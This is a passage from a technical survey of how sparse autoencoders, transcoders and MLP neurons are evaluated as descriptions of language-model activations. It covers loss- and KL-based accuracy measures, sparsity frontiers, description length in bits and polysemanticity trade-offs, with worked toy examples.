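To find out whether an error matters to the model, researchers put the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of x, run the remaining layers and look at the predictions. CE degradation is the resulting rise in cross-entropy loss:

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{recon}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}.$$

It is hard to tell whether a rise of, say, 0.2 is large. Loss recovered puts it on a scale where 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as setting the activation to zero:

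$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{recon}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}}.$$

This scale is too generous. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor description recovers most of the loss, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object. They suggested asking how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss. If L(C) is the loss of a model from the same family trained with compute C, then

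$$\text{compute recovered} = \frac{C'}{C_{\text{orig}}}, \qquad \text{where } L(C') = \text{CE}_{\text{recon}}.$$

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but its compute recovered was only 10%, which means that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute (OpenAI, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, 2024).

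Both figures can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, and zeroing the activation raises the loss to 14. A model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of $2.0 \times 10^{0.05}$, or about 2.24. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.24 therefore recovers 98% of the loss but only 10% of the compute. With a CE degradation of just 0.1, the compute recovered would still be only 38%. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a small gap in loss can represent much of what the model learned in training.

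Compute recovered is hard to use outside a large laboratory because it requires the loss curve for a family of models. It also does not identify which abilities the model has lost. A model with an SAE inserted may fail at different tasks from a smaller model with the same loss.

All three measures depend only on the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution P of the original model with the distribution Q of the altered one:

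$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary and researchers average the result over the text. If real text followed the model's own probabilities exactly, average CE degradation and average KL divergence would be equal. They come apart where the model is wrong. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5. If the altered model gives it 0.7, the loss falls by 0.34, but the KL divergence is 0.09. As a prediction this is an improvement, but as a description of the original model it is an error.

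*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE that reconstructs, for each token, the layer whose state matters most to the prediction. With 64 active latents in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it had a CE degradation of −0.20 and a loss recovered of 1.03, both better than a perfect copy would score. An ordinary TopK SAE had a CE degradation of 0.10, but its KL divergence was less than a quarter as large and its normalised squared error was 0.13 instead of 0.24. The layer selection normally uses the correct next token, but selecting by the model's own top prediction gave the same improvement. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the decoder to match the original model's distribution, the KL divergence fell by 80% and the CE degradation rose to 0.07. They attribute the lower loss to the removal of parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. That may make the features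 more useful, but it also means that the SAE describes a somewhat different model.

A low average KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction preserves every behaviour. Deshpande's modified SAEs did no worse than ordinary ones on KL divergence over natural text, but they did worse on a standard test in which GPT-2 must identify who receives something in a sentence. KL divergence also doesn't measure how the model arrives at its output, so a reconstruction can score well by making the later layers compute that output differently.

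### How two methods can swap places

In this invented example, a model's activations have two independent coordinates. The first is equally likely to be 3 or −3, and the second is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The model has only two output tokens, "yes" and "no", and their probabilities depend only on the second coordinate. The probability of "yes" is 0.9 if that coordinate is 1, 0.1 if it is −1, and 0.5 if it is 0.

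Methods A and B each have one unit per coordinate, but they add the units in a different order. With a budget of one unit, method A keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, while method B does the reverse. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so method A has an FVU of 1/10 and method B has one of 9/10. Method B leaves the output unchanged. Method A always predicts 0.5, and its KL divergence is

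$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

| | FVU with one unit | KL with one unit | Units needed for FVU ≤ 0.1 | Units needed for KL ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1 | 2 |
| Method B | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Method A is sparser at matched FVU, and method B is sparser at matched KL divergence. Both results are valid, but method A is better for finding out what information the activation contains, and method B is better for finding out how the model uses it. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this kind of reversal between neurons and transcoders.

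### The error term

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to rebuild is the error term. We can write the activation exactly as

$$x = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + e(x), \qquad e(x) = x - \hat{x}.$$

If we count the error term e(x) as one more unit, every description becomes perfectly accurate. An SAE description with an L0 of 50 and an FVU of 0.2 becomes one with an L0 of 51 and an FVU of 0, and its CE degradation and KL divergence also drop to zero. But unlike the other 50 units, the error term is a dense vector that points in a different direction on every token, and in GPT-2 small it takes 768 numbers to specify. We could throw away the dictionary and keep only the error term, which would give perfect accuracy with an L0 of 1. So if a description includes an error term, its L0 needs to be reported alongside its accuracy without that term.

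Keeping the error term in experiments is useful because, if a researcher changes one latent and adds the original error back, any change in the output comes from that latent and not from flaws in the reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues do this in two of SAEBench's tests, but they omit the error in a third because including it made the scores slightly worse. The danger is that the error may carry important parts of the computation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that a significant amount of the causal effect on a model's performance can pass through the error.

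The error is also partly predictable. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. In the middle layers studied, the part that a linear function can't predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. If this trend continues, wider dictionaries alone won't remove that part.

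According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found that SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later work found no such difference when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. How much an error raises the loss therefore depends on its direction as well as its size, which is another reason not to rely on FVU alone.

### Comparing along a frontier

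Suppose that method A has an L0 of 50 and an FVU of 0.10, and method B has an L0 of 80 and an FVU of 0.06. We can't tell from these figures which is better, because A is sparser and B is more accurate. We need to know how accurate A is at an L0 of 80, or what L0 it needs to reach an FVU of 0.06. The usual solution is to run each method at several levels of sparsity and plot accuracy against L0. One method is clearly better if it is more accurate at every L0, but if the curves cross, the better method depends on the range of L0 we care about.

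Some comparisons fix L0 and report accuracy. For example, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) pairs each new SAE with an existing one whose L0 is within 2%, then compares their squared error, CE degradation and loss recovered. Other comparisons fix accuracy and report L0, which compares sparsity more directly. Either way, an exact match may not exist, because only some methods let researchers set L0 precisely. Gao and colleagues therefore interpolated between the trained SAEs.

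Karvonen and colleagues plotted accuracy and the other metrics in their benchmark against L0, including how well a language model can describe the latents and how cleanly the latents separate different concepts. They trained over 200 SAEs of different designs on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, aiming for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Many of the metrics change with sparsity, so a new SAE could score higher than an old one only because its L0 is different. They recommend training several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200 before claiming an improvement.

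The plots also show that the designs differed clearly in loss recovered below an L0 of about 100, with BatchTopK highest and ReLU lowest, while most were about equally good between 100 and 500. More accurate designs did not reliably score better on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, were less accurate than TopK and BatchTopK at a given L0 but scored best on several tests of whether latents match separate concepts. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions some of those tests.

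### Width, data and training objective

Even when full frontiers are compared, one method can do better for reasons unrelated to its units, such as dictionary width. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare squared error between SAEs of different widths, since a wider dictionary has more latents to choose from and can reach a low error more easily. SAEBench therefore has separate sets of SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

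Training data also has to match. SAEBench trained all its SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. *Aligned Training* uses 50 million tokens for most of its experiments but 500 million when it compares its SAEs with SAEBench's. SAEs trained on equal amounts of data can still differ in training compute, because a wider SAE needs more compute per token.

The training objective can change the result even more. On GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs to minimise squared error and "end-to-end" SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output with the SAE inserted. Both kinds had an L1 penalty and started with the same dictionary width. At nearly the same CE degradation (0.145 and 0.144), L0 was 69.4 for the ordinary SAE and 27.5 for the end-to-end SAE. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary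 SAEs a wider dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably improve them.

The end-to-end SAE was much worse than the ordinary one at reproducing the model's activations in later layers, so the model may have been reaching similar outputs by a different route. We therefore can't conclude that the end-to-end SAE simply needs 60% fewer units. Adding a penalty for errors in later layers largely solved the problem of reproducing those activations. The resulting SAE had an L0 of 36.8 and a CE degradation of 0.125, so it was still sparser and more accurate than the ordinary one.

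A short round of end-to-end fine-tuning can provide much of the benefit of full end-to-end training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and added KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced CE degradation by 20 to 50%. Scores on SAEBench's other tests rose in some cases and fell in others. If only one of two methods has been fine-tuned this way, a comparison at matched CE degradation partly measures that difference in training. Briefly fine-tuning both in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

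The descriptions being compared should also replace the same number of layers at once, because errors from different layers can build up. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained end to end were more sensitive than parameter subcomponents to differences between the training and evaluation set-ups.

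## Converting unit counts into bits

Specifying which 50 of 262,144 units are active takes more information than specifying which 50 of 20,480 are, but L0 is 50 in both cases. L0 also leaves out how many coefficients each unit has. Description length reflects both differences. It is the number of bits (yes-or-no answers) a sender must transmit for a receiver with the same coding scheme to rebuild the activation. Any kind of unit can be described in bits, so description length can serve as a common measure across feature bases.

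### The cost of an active unit

Suppose the sender and the receiver share a dictionary of eight latents, and two of them are active on a token. Naming one of eight latents takes three bits, because 2³ = 8. Each coefficient takes another four bits if we round it to one of 16 levels. The message is therefore 2 × (3 + 4) = 14 bits. The receiver looks up the two directions, multiplies each by its coefficient and adds the results.

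With B bits per coefficient and a dictionary width of D, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{DL} \;\lesssim\; L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses this formula as an upper bound. It is usually too high, partly because it includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the latents. Eight latents form only 28 pairs, so naming a pair takes log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits rather than the formula's six. The formula also uses labels of equal length, whereas a good code gives common latents shorter labels, as Morse code does with common letters.

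Entropy gives a tighter figure. Let $p_i(z)$ be the share of tokens on which unit i has the rounded coefficient z, including zero. The best code for that unit alone takes an average of $H(p_i)$ bits per token, and the description length is the sum over all units:

$$H(p_i) = -\sum_z p_i(z)\log_2 p_i(z), \qquad \text{DL} = \sum_i H(p_i).$$

The entropy of a unit that is either on or off depends only on how often it is on. A latent active on 1% of tokens takes about 0.08 bits per token to encode, one active on half of them takes one bit, and one that is always on takes none. So a unit with the same strength on every token adds one to L0 but nothing to the description length.

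Adding up the entropies ignores any relationship between units. A code could save bits by exploiting latents that tend to occur together, but the receiver would then have to interpret them jointly, and a dictionary of D latents has on the order of D² pairs, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Ayonrinde and colleagues want each latent to be understandable on its own. They call this property independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several active latents should be roughly the explanations of the single latents put together. An SAE's linear decoder meets this requirement because each latent adds its own vector to the output. A nonlinear decoder might compress further, but the meaning of one coefficient could then depend on all the others.

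### The GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They assume 8-bit coefficients without the sign bit, since the latents are never negative, so B = 7. This gives

$$65 \times (7 + \log_2 25{,}000) \approx 65 \times 21.6 \approx 1{,}405 \text{ bits per token}.$$

Sending the 768 coordinates of the activation directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. (The coordinates can be negative, so they really need the eighth bit too, which would make it 6,144.)

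A one-hot code is at the opposite extreme. It has a separate latent for every possible activation, so its L0 is 1. The SAE's training text comes in sequences of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so Ayonrinde and colleagues set D to 50,257¹²⁸. The index then takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits. The coefficient adds seven bits, so the formula gives about 2,006 bits, but they report 13,993.

In an online discussion, a reader who had calculated 1,999 bits asked where the larger figure came from. One of the paper's authors replied that they had also multiplied by seven, the number of bits in a coefficient. But the formula adds those bits to the index bits instead of multiplying the two. The author pointed out that 1,999 bits is still more than the SAE's 1,405. The SAE's description remains the shortest of the three, but the correction moves the one-hot code from last to second, ahead of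 the dense activation.

Matching the accuracy of the descriptions makes a bigger difference. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the other two codes as lossless, which they acknowledge is slightly unfair. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits per coordinate to send a vector with 7% of its variance missing. That comes to about 1,470 bits for GPT-2's 768 coordinates, and correlations between the coordinates would reduce it further. The SAE's figure can also be reduced. If all 25,000 latents were active equally often, the on-off entropy would be about 652 bits instead of the 950 that the bound gives for labels, for a total of about 1,107. At equal accuracy, the SAE may well give the shorter code, but the difference is probably much smaller than the factor of four in the original comparison.

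### How much depends on the precision

We can use the same bound to compare neurons with latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski's sign-split neurons in Gemma 3 4B number 20,480 per layer, and one transcoder for that model has about 262,144 latents. With B = 7, 50 active units cost

$$50 \times (7 + \log_2 20{,}480) \approx 1{,}066 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50 \times (7 + \log_2 262{,}144) = 1{,}250$$

bits respectively. The transcoder would need an L0 of about 43 to match the 50 neurons. If we count only the 67% of its latents that were active at least once in Shabalin and Piotrowski's sample, its cost falls to about 1,221 bits.

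Splitting neurons by sign doesn't change the total of 1,066 bits. Without the split there are 10,240 neurons, so each label is one bit shorter, but each coefficient needs an extra bit for its sign.

The choice of B matters more, as the table shows.

| Bits per coefficient | GPT-2 SAE (65 of 25,000) | GPT-2 activation (768 numbers) | 50 of 20,480 neurons | 50 of 262,144 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
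| 1 | 1,015 | 768 | 766 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,080 | 1,536 | 816 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,210 | 3,072 | 916 | 1,100 |
| 7 | 1,405 | 5,376 | 1,066 | 1,250 |
| 16 | 1,990 | 12,288 | 1,516 | 1,700 |

The GPT-2 SAE's advantage over the dense activation grows from nothing to a factor of six as B rises, because the dense code consists entirely of coefficients. The gap between the neurons and the transcoder latents stays at 184 bits, but only because both columns use the same B. If the neurons needed ten bits per coefficient to reach a given accuracy and the latents only five, the neurons would take 1,216 bits and the latents 1,150. A difference of about 3.7 bits per coefficient is enough to reverse the order, so we have to measure the precision each basis needs before comparing them in bits.

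### Choosing a dictionary by its code length

Ayonrinde and colleagues do measure it in their method for selecting an SAE. They fix a permitted loss, train SAEs of various widths and sparsities that meet it, and round the coefficients as coarsely as that loss allows. They then calculate the entropies and choose the SAE with the shortest description. This follows the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a formal version of Occam's razor.

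One experiment compared the description lengths of SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. All the SAEs had about the same squared error on test images, 0.0150, and rounding the nonzero coefficients to about five bits changed it by about 0.0001. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long descriptions because they had many coefficients to send. Their latents were small spots or dense patterns like those from PCA. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because identifying which latents were active took many bits. Their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an SAE between these extremes, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

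Choosing the lowest L0 would have selected the whole digits, which are close to memorised examples, so this is a good example of what description length can add. But the evidence for preferring strokes is that they look more sensible in the pictures, and handwritten digits are an unusually easy case. For language models, the paper includes only the GPT-2 calculation.

Doubling the dictionary size adds just one bit per active unit, so description length penalizes very wide dictionaries only weakly. For the GPT-2 SAE, going by the bound, a dictionary of 50,000 latents would not increase description length if it lowered L0 from 65 to 62.

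The paper's clearest case against L0 is a toy model of feature splitting, in which narrower latents take over the work of broader ones. Two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each feature and use both when A and B occur together. Or it can have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", of which at most one is active at a time. The reconstructions are identical. Writing $p_{AB}$ for the probability that both features are present, we get:

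| | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | $p_A + p_B$ | $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$ |
| Bits | $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ | $H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$ |

Here H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The third latent lowers L0 whenever A and B ever occur together, but it does not always save bits. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens, and the third latent lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the number of bits from 0.938 to 0.954. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, the third latent lowers L0 to 0.12 and the number of bits to 0.685. The third latent saves bits when A and B occur together on more than about 2.5% of tokens.

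Both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases, so coding the latents jointly would take the same number of bits for either, 0.680 in the 8% case. The whole difference between 0.938 and 0.685 comes from coding each latent separately. Summing entropies therefore gives a lower total to dictionaries whose latents are nearly independent of each other. That preference is reasonable if we want to study latents one at a time, but it is an assumption beyond Occam's razor.

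For hierarchical features, too, the description with the lower L0 can take more bits. Every bird is an animal, so an SAE trained for sparsity can activate one unit instead of two on bird tokens by learning "bird" and "other animal" as separate latents. A hierarchical code instead includes "animal" first, and then includes "bird" only when "animal" is active. If half of all tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the separate latents take 1.62 bits with an L0 of 0.5, while the hierarchy takes 1.5 bits with an L0 of 0.75. The hierarchy's saving in bits shrinks for rarer features, and is less than 1% if only 10% of tokens concern animals.

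### Comparing blocks with single latents

A block of b coefficients needs only one label, so k active blocks out of G take about k(bB + log₂ G) bits. This can save many bits on labels. Picking 16 of 4,096 blocks takes log₂ C(4096, 16) ≈ 148 bits, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. If each block has three coefficients, an SAE with the same numbers of directions and active coefficients has to pick 48 of 12,288 latents, which takes about 449 bits. However, the SAE can pick any combination of latents, while the block code has to use coefficients in fixed groups of three.

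Fel and colleagues use description length to weigh these effects against each other for DINOv3, an image model. They add up four code lengths at a permitted error δ:

$$L_\delta(x) = \underbrace{\log_2 \binom{G}{k}}_{\text{which blocks}} + \underbrace{L_\delta(z)}_{\text{coefficients}} + \underbrace{L_\delta(r)}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N} L_{\text{dict}}}_{\text{dictionary}}.$$

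The residual r is the error term, and N is the number of tokens over which they spread the cost of the dictionary. The middle two terms are

$$L_\delta(z) = \sum_g p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \tfrac12 \Big(\log_2 \frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\Big)_+, \qquad L_\delta(r) = \sum_a \tfrac12 \Big(\log_2 \frac{\lambda_a}{\delta}\Big)_+,$$

where $p_g$ is how often block g is active, $\sigma_{gj}^2$ are the variances of its coefficients (along their principal axes) when it is active, and $\lambda_a$ are the variances of the residual along its own principal axes. The subscript + turns negative values into zero. A coefficient whose variance is 16 times the permitted error costs two bits, and one whose variance is below the permitted error costs nothing. In practice Fel and colleagues use a smoothed version, ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ).

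With this approach, the permitted error determines the precision, so there is no need to choose B. Poor reconstruction also increases a method's total bit count, because the residual takes more bits to encode.

To choose δ, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave them to simple predictors trained on the originals. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until the activations retained only about 80% of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90%. They therefore used 20% as their main error level and repeated the analysis at 10%, 5% and 1%.

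Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers, covering 96 combinations of block size, number of blocks and number of active blocks for each of their three designs. Block sizes ranged from 1, which is an SAE, to 32. In the design with perpendicular directions inside each block, blocks of two to four gave the shortest description at the 20% level, for every number of blocks and every L0. The best size tended to fall as the number of blocks grew. The other designs also worked best with small or moderate blocks, although the best size for the least constrained one was between one and three, so larger blocks sometimes gave no improvement over an SAE. The minima were shallow and the grid was coarse, so the researchers regard only the direction of the effect as reliable.

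Each of these comparisons holds the number of units fixed while the block size varies, so the SAE has a third as many directions and active coefficients as the featurizer with blocks of three. The residual term adds bits to the SAE's description length for its lower accuracy, which makes the comparison fair for these two particular codes. An SAE with three times as many latents might still have done better.

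Fel and colleagues also checked how many of their available dimensions the blocks used. The average stable rank stayed between two and four even when blocks had 16 dimensions available, which fits the result in bits. By another measure, which gives more weight to minor directions, blocks of 16 used roughly ten dimensions in two of the designs and about three in the other. The conclusion that DINOv3's concepts are about three-dimensional therefore depends partly on how we count dimensions.

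In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three models that predict how a road scene will develop and plan a car's movements. They trained dictionaries of 1,024 blocks, 64 of them active at a time, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 dimensions per block. Larger blocks often gave better reconstructions, but blocks of four dimensions had the shortest description in all three models at all four error levels. This held in all 216 sensitivity comparisons, which varied the number of bits counted for storing the dictionary (down to zero), the number of tokens those bits are spread over, and the way noise enters the calculation. Four was the smallest size tested, so blocks of two, or an SAE, might have done better still.

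The main comparison includes SAEs and shows why unit counts can mislead. Each method selects 64 units per token from a dictionary of 4,096 directions. In the runs with more training data, an ordinary SAE explained 68% of the variance on average and an ordinary block featurizer 75%. But each of the block featurizer's units is a block of four, so it uses 256 coefficients per token, while the SAE uses 64. Both methods allow negative values, so each coefficient takes eight bits, and the bound is 1,280 bits for the SAE and 2,688 for the block featurizer. An SAE with 128 active latents would be a closer match, at 2,560 bits.

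Since features differ in dimension, the shortest code would presumably use blocks of several sizes. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this on synthetic data with blocks of one, two and three dimensions. Selecting the blocks with the largest coefficients favoured the largest blocks, and correcting for block size favoured the smallest. A score inspired by description length, which subtracts a penalty proportional to a block's size, failed in a similar way. By their measurements, mixed sizes would have reached a lower loss than equal blocks if each feature had ended up in the right block. But features settled into blocks early in training, and moving one later would have raised the loss for a long time, so training may not find a better code even when one exists.

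### Compression and features with a single meaning

A short, accurate description can still consist of units that mix several concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this problem mathematically. They borrow the terms "rate" and "distortion" from information theory, but their rate is L0, not a number of bits, and they assume that the sender and receiver already share the dictionary. Distortion is the mean squared error. They measure polysemanticity by comparing each of the SAE's m directions with the true concept directions:

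$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(\hat v_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

P is zero when every latent points along a single concept, and rises as latents mix concepts.

Their most general theorem is that lowering the permitted polysemanticity can never reduce the smallest achievable L0 at a given error, or the smallest achievable error at a given L0. This follows from the definitions, since a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The theorem applies to any SAE, but it doesn't guarantee that either minimum will increase.

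To get a definite figure, they assume that concepts are perpendicular directions, each either present or absent, and that every latent is a plain sum of some of them. If each latent in an SAE stands for one concept, L0 and distortion add up to the average number of concepts present, because each concept that occurs adds either one active latent or one unit of squared error. A latent that mixes concepts can lower this sum. If the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, any SAE without mixed latents needs a higher L0 to be as accurate.

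An SAE with only two latents for three concepts, i, j and k, can use one latent for j and one for k and ignore i, or it can replace the latent for j with one for "i plus j". The mixed latent does better when i and j occur together and worse when j occurs without i, so it gives a lower error if i is present in more than half of the cases where j is. The better choice therefore depends on how often the concepts occur together, which Mencattini and colleagues show can differ from how strongly they are correlated.

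Measuring in bits would not remove this incentive to merge concepts. If two concepts always occur together, on 10% of tokens, two separate latents have an L0 of 0.2 and take 0.938 bits. A single merged latent has an L0 of 0.1 and takes 0.469 bits, with the same accuracy. Nobody could separate these two concepts from the activations alone, so merging them may be reasonable. But the incentive also applies, more weakly, to concepts that usually but not always occur together. Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, where the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and again found the predicted trade-off.

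The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so the researchers tested whether existing interpretability scores behave as P should. They took pairs of TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from SAEBench in which one SAE was at least as sparse and as accurate as the other, and better in at least one respect. They expected from their theory that the more compressed SAE would be more polysemantic. Yet in 89% of the pairs, it had the better interpretability score, based on a language model's attempts to describe the latents. They concluded that the score is unreliable. But their theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within given limits, so it doesn't guarantee that the more compressed of two trained SAEs is more polysemantic. The more compressed SAEs may really have been easier to interpret in this range.

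### Who pays for the dictionary

The receiver can't decode anything without the dictionary. For the GPT-2 SAE, the dictionary is the decoder, whose 25,000 × 768 (19.2 million) numbers take about 134 million bits at seven bits each. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave this out because the sender transmits the decoder only once, while the coefficients are new for every token. Including it would add about 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens, 134 over a million, and 134,000 over a single prompt of 1,000 tokens. Their argument is therefore sound for a dictionary that describes a large body of text, but much weaker for an explanation of a few prompts.

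It also fails if the dictionary grows with the data. A one-hot code for a dataset of a billion tokens would need only log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 30 bits per token for the index, compared with 1,405 for the SAE, but its dictionary would have to store every activation, at 5,376 bits per token. Unless we count the dictionary's bits, memorising the data gives the shortest description.

Fel and colleagues' fourth term charges ½ log₂ N bits for each free number in the dictionary. For 4,096 blocks of three in DINOv3, that comes to about 94 bits per token if N is one million and just over one bit if N is 100 million. Another option is to include the charge in training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) minimises

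$$\lVert X - DR\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert R\rVert_1 + \sum_{k} \lVert r_k\rVert_\infty,$$

where the columns of D are now the dictionary's directions, R contains the coefficients, and $r_k$ holds all the coefficients of unit k across the data. The three terms correspond to the costs of the residual, the coefficients and the units themselves. The last term depends on the largest coefficient that a unit ever has, so a unit that training never uses costs nothing.

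A receiver who has the model already knows the neurons' output directions, so the neuron dictionary requires no additional bits, while an SAE or transcoder dictionary does. This widens the gap between 1,066 and 1,250 bits, although only slightly over a large dataset.

### Whether short codes are understandable

If the receiver has the whole model, the sender can transmit the text itself, which is a far shorter message than any of these. A GPT-2 token takes at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. The receiver can then compute every activation exactly by running the model on the text, but this doesn't help anyone understand the model.

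Proponents of description length can reply that Ayonrinde and colleagues look only for the shortest code whose parts a person can understand separately, and a program that runs GPT-2 is not such a code. This answers the example, but it means that the choice of code depends heavily on this restriction as well as on length. The restriction isn't enough by itself, since the latents for whole digits and for pairs of concepts satisfy it too. Bricken and colleagues also found that the total information in a description did not generally track how interpretable its latents seemed, which is a further reason for caution. In synthetic experiments, however, some of the same researchers saw the entropy change direction at dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features, and Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with the turning point they found on MNIST.

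### Describing activations or describing computation

A list of active latents describes a layer's activation on a given token, but not how the model computed it. In another online discussion, a sceptic asked in what sense SAEs give a short description of a network. One could describe the network as an arithmetic circuit and count its connections, but the sceptic doubted that a description using SAEs would have fewer connections than even the original network.

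A defender of SAEs agreed that an SAE gives a longer description of the network alone than neurons do, but claimed that SAEs have an advantage in describing what the network does on a dataset, by listing which parts are active on each input. The sceptic replied that this advantage depends on what counts as a "part", when a part counts as "active" and how the list is compressed. The defender had no formal definition to offer. This is a serious gap, because code lengths can't settle the comparison until those questions are answered.

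Transcoders partly close this gap because their latents stand in for part of the computation, but the bit count then largely ignores how many layers a latent writes to. A CLT latent that writes to ten layers needs one label and one coefficient, while ten PLT latents that do the same job need ten of each. The CLT therefore appears to need a tenth as many bits per token, even though its latent uses ten output vectors. Those vectors are counted only in the dictionary term, which nearly vanishes when averaged over a large dataset. Bit counts therefore make a block of three coefficients comparable with a single latent, but they don't make a latent that acts on one layer comparable with one that acts on ten. Assigning bit counts to pieces of the weights, as some researchers do when they cluster parameter subcomponents, stays closer to the computation.

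A different proposal is to measure the length of a formal proof about the model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues that uses interpretability to prove limits on a model's loss, in which a better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs. Such a proof includes every step needed to get from the weights to the behaviour, so its length accounts for all of the machinery involved.

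## MLP neurons compared with learned features

Neurons need no training, and together they reproduce the MLP exactly, with no error term. Learned dictionaries lack these advantages, but for several years most researchers assumed that they gave much sparser descriptions. Dunefsky and colleagues expected interpretable features to combine so many neurons that circuits made of neurons would be too large to study. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues described neurons as polysemantic and hard to interpret, and built their circuits from learned features instead. Two studies from 2026 tested this assumption directly and found that neurons matched or beat learned features on several measures but were clearly worse on others.

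### Anthropic's neuron baseline

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic included neurons as a baseline for their CLTs. They built a replacement model, in which the dictionary's output replaces every MLP's output while attention runs as usual. They then measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's, using only prompts that the original completes correctly with less than 80% confidence. For an 18-layer model, the largest CLT matched on 50% of the prompts. CLTs did better than PLTs with the same total number of latents.

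The neuron baseline sets every neuron below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A higher threshold leaves fewer neurons active and makes them easier to interpret, since a neuron's strongest activations tend to be the most interpretable, but it also removes more of the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that, at equal sparsity, neurons were worse than transcoders at reproducing both the MLP outputs and the model's predictions.

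Ameisen and colleagues still considered neurons usable for tracing circuits. Arora and colleagues object that the baseline never tested this. The baseline keeps neurons by how active they are, whereas Anthropic's circuits keep latents by how much they influence the output. A strongly active neuron may have no influence on the prediction being studied.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues applied the same method to neurons and latents. They used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs from the open collection Llama Scope, and four subject-verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. Each example pairs a prompt with a counterfactual prompt that requires the other verb form.

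| Task | Prompt and verb | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

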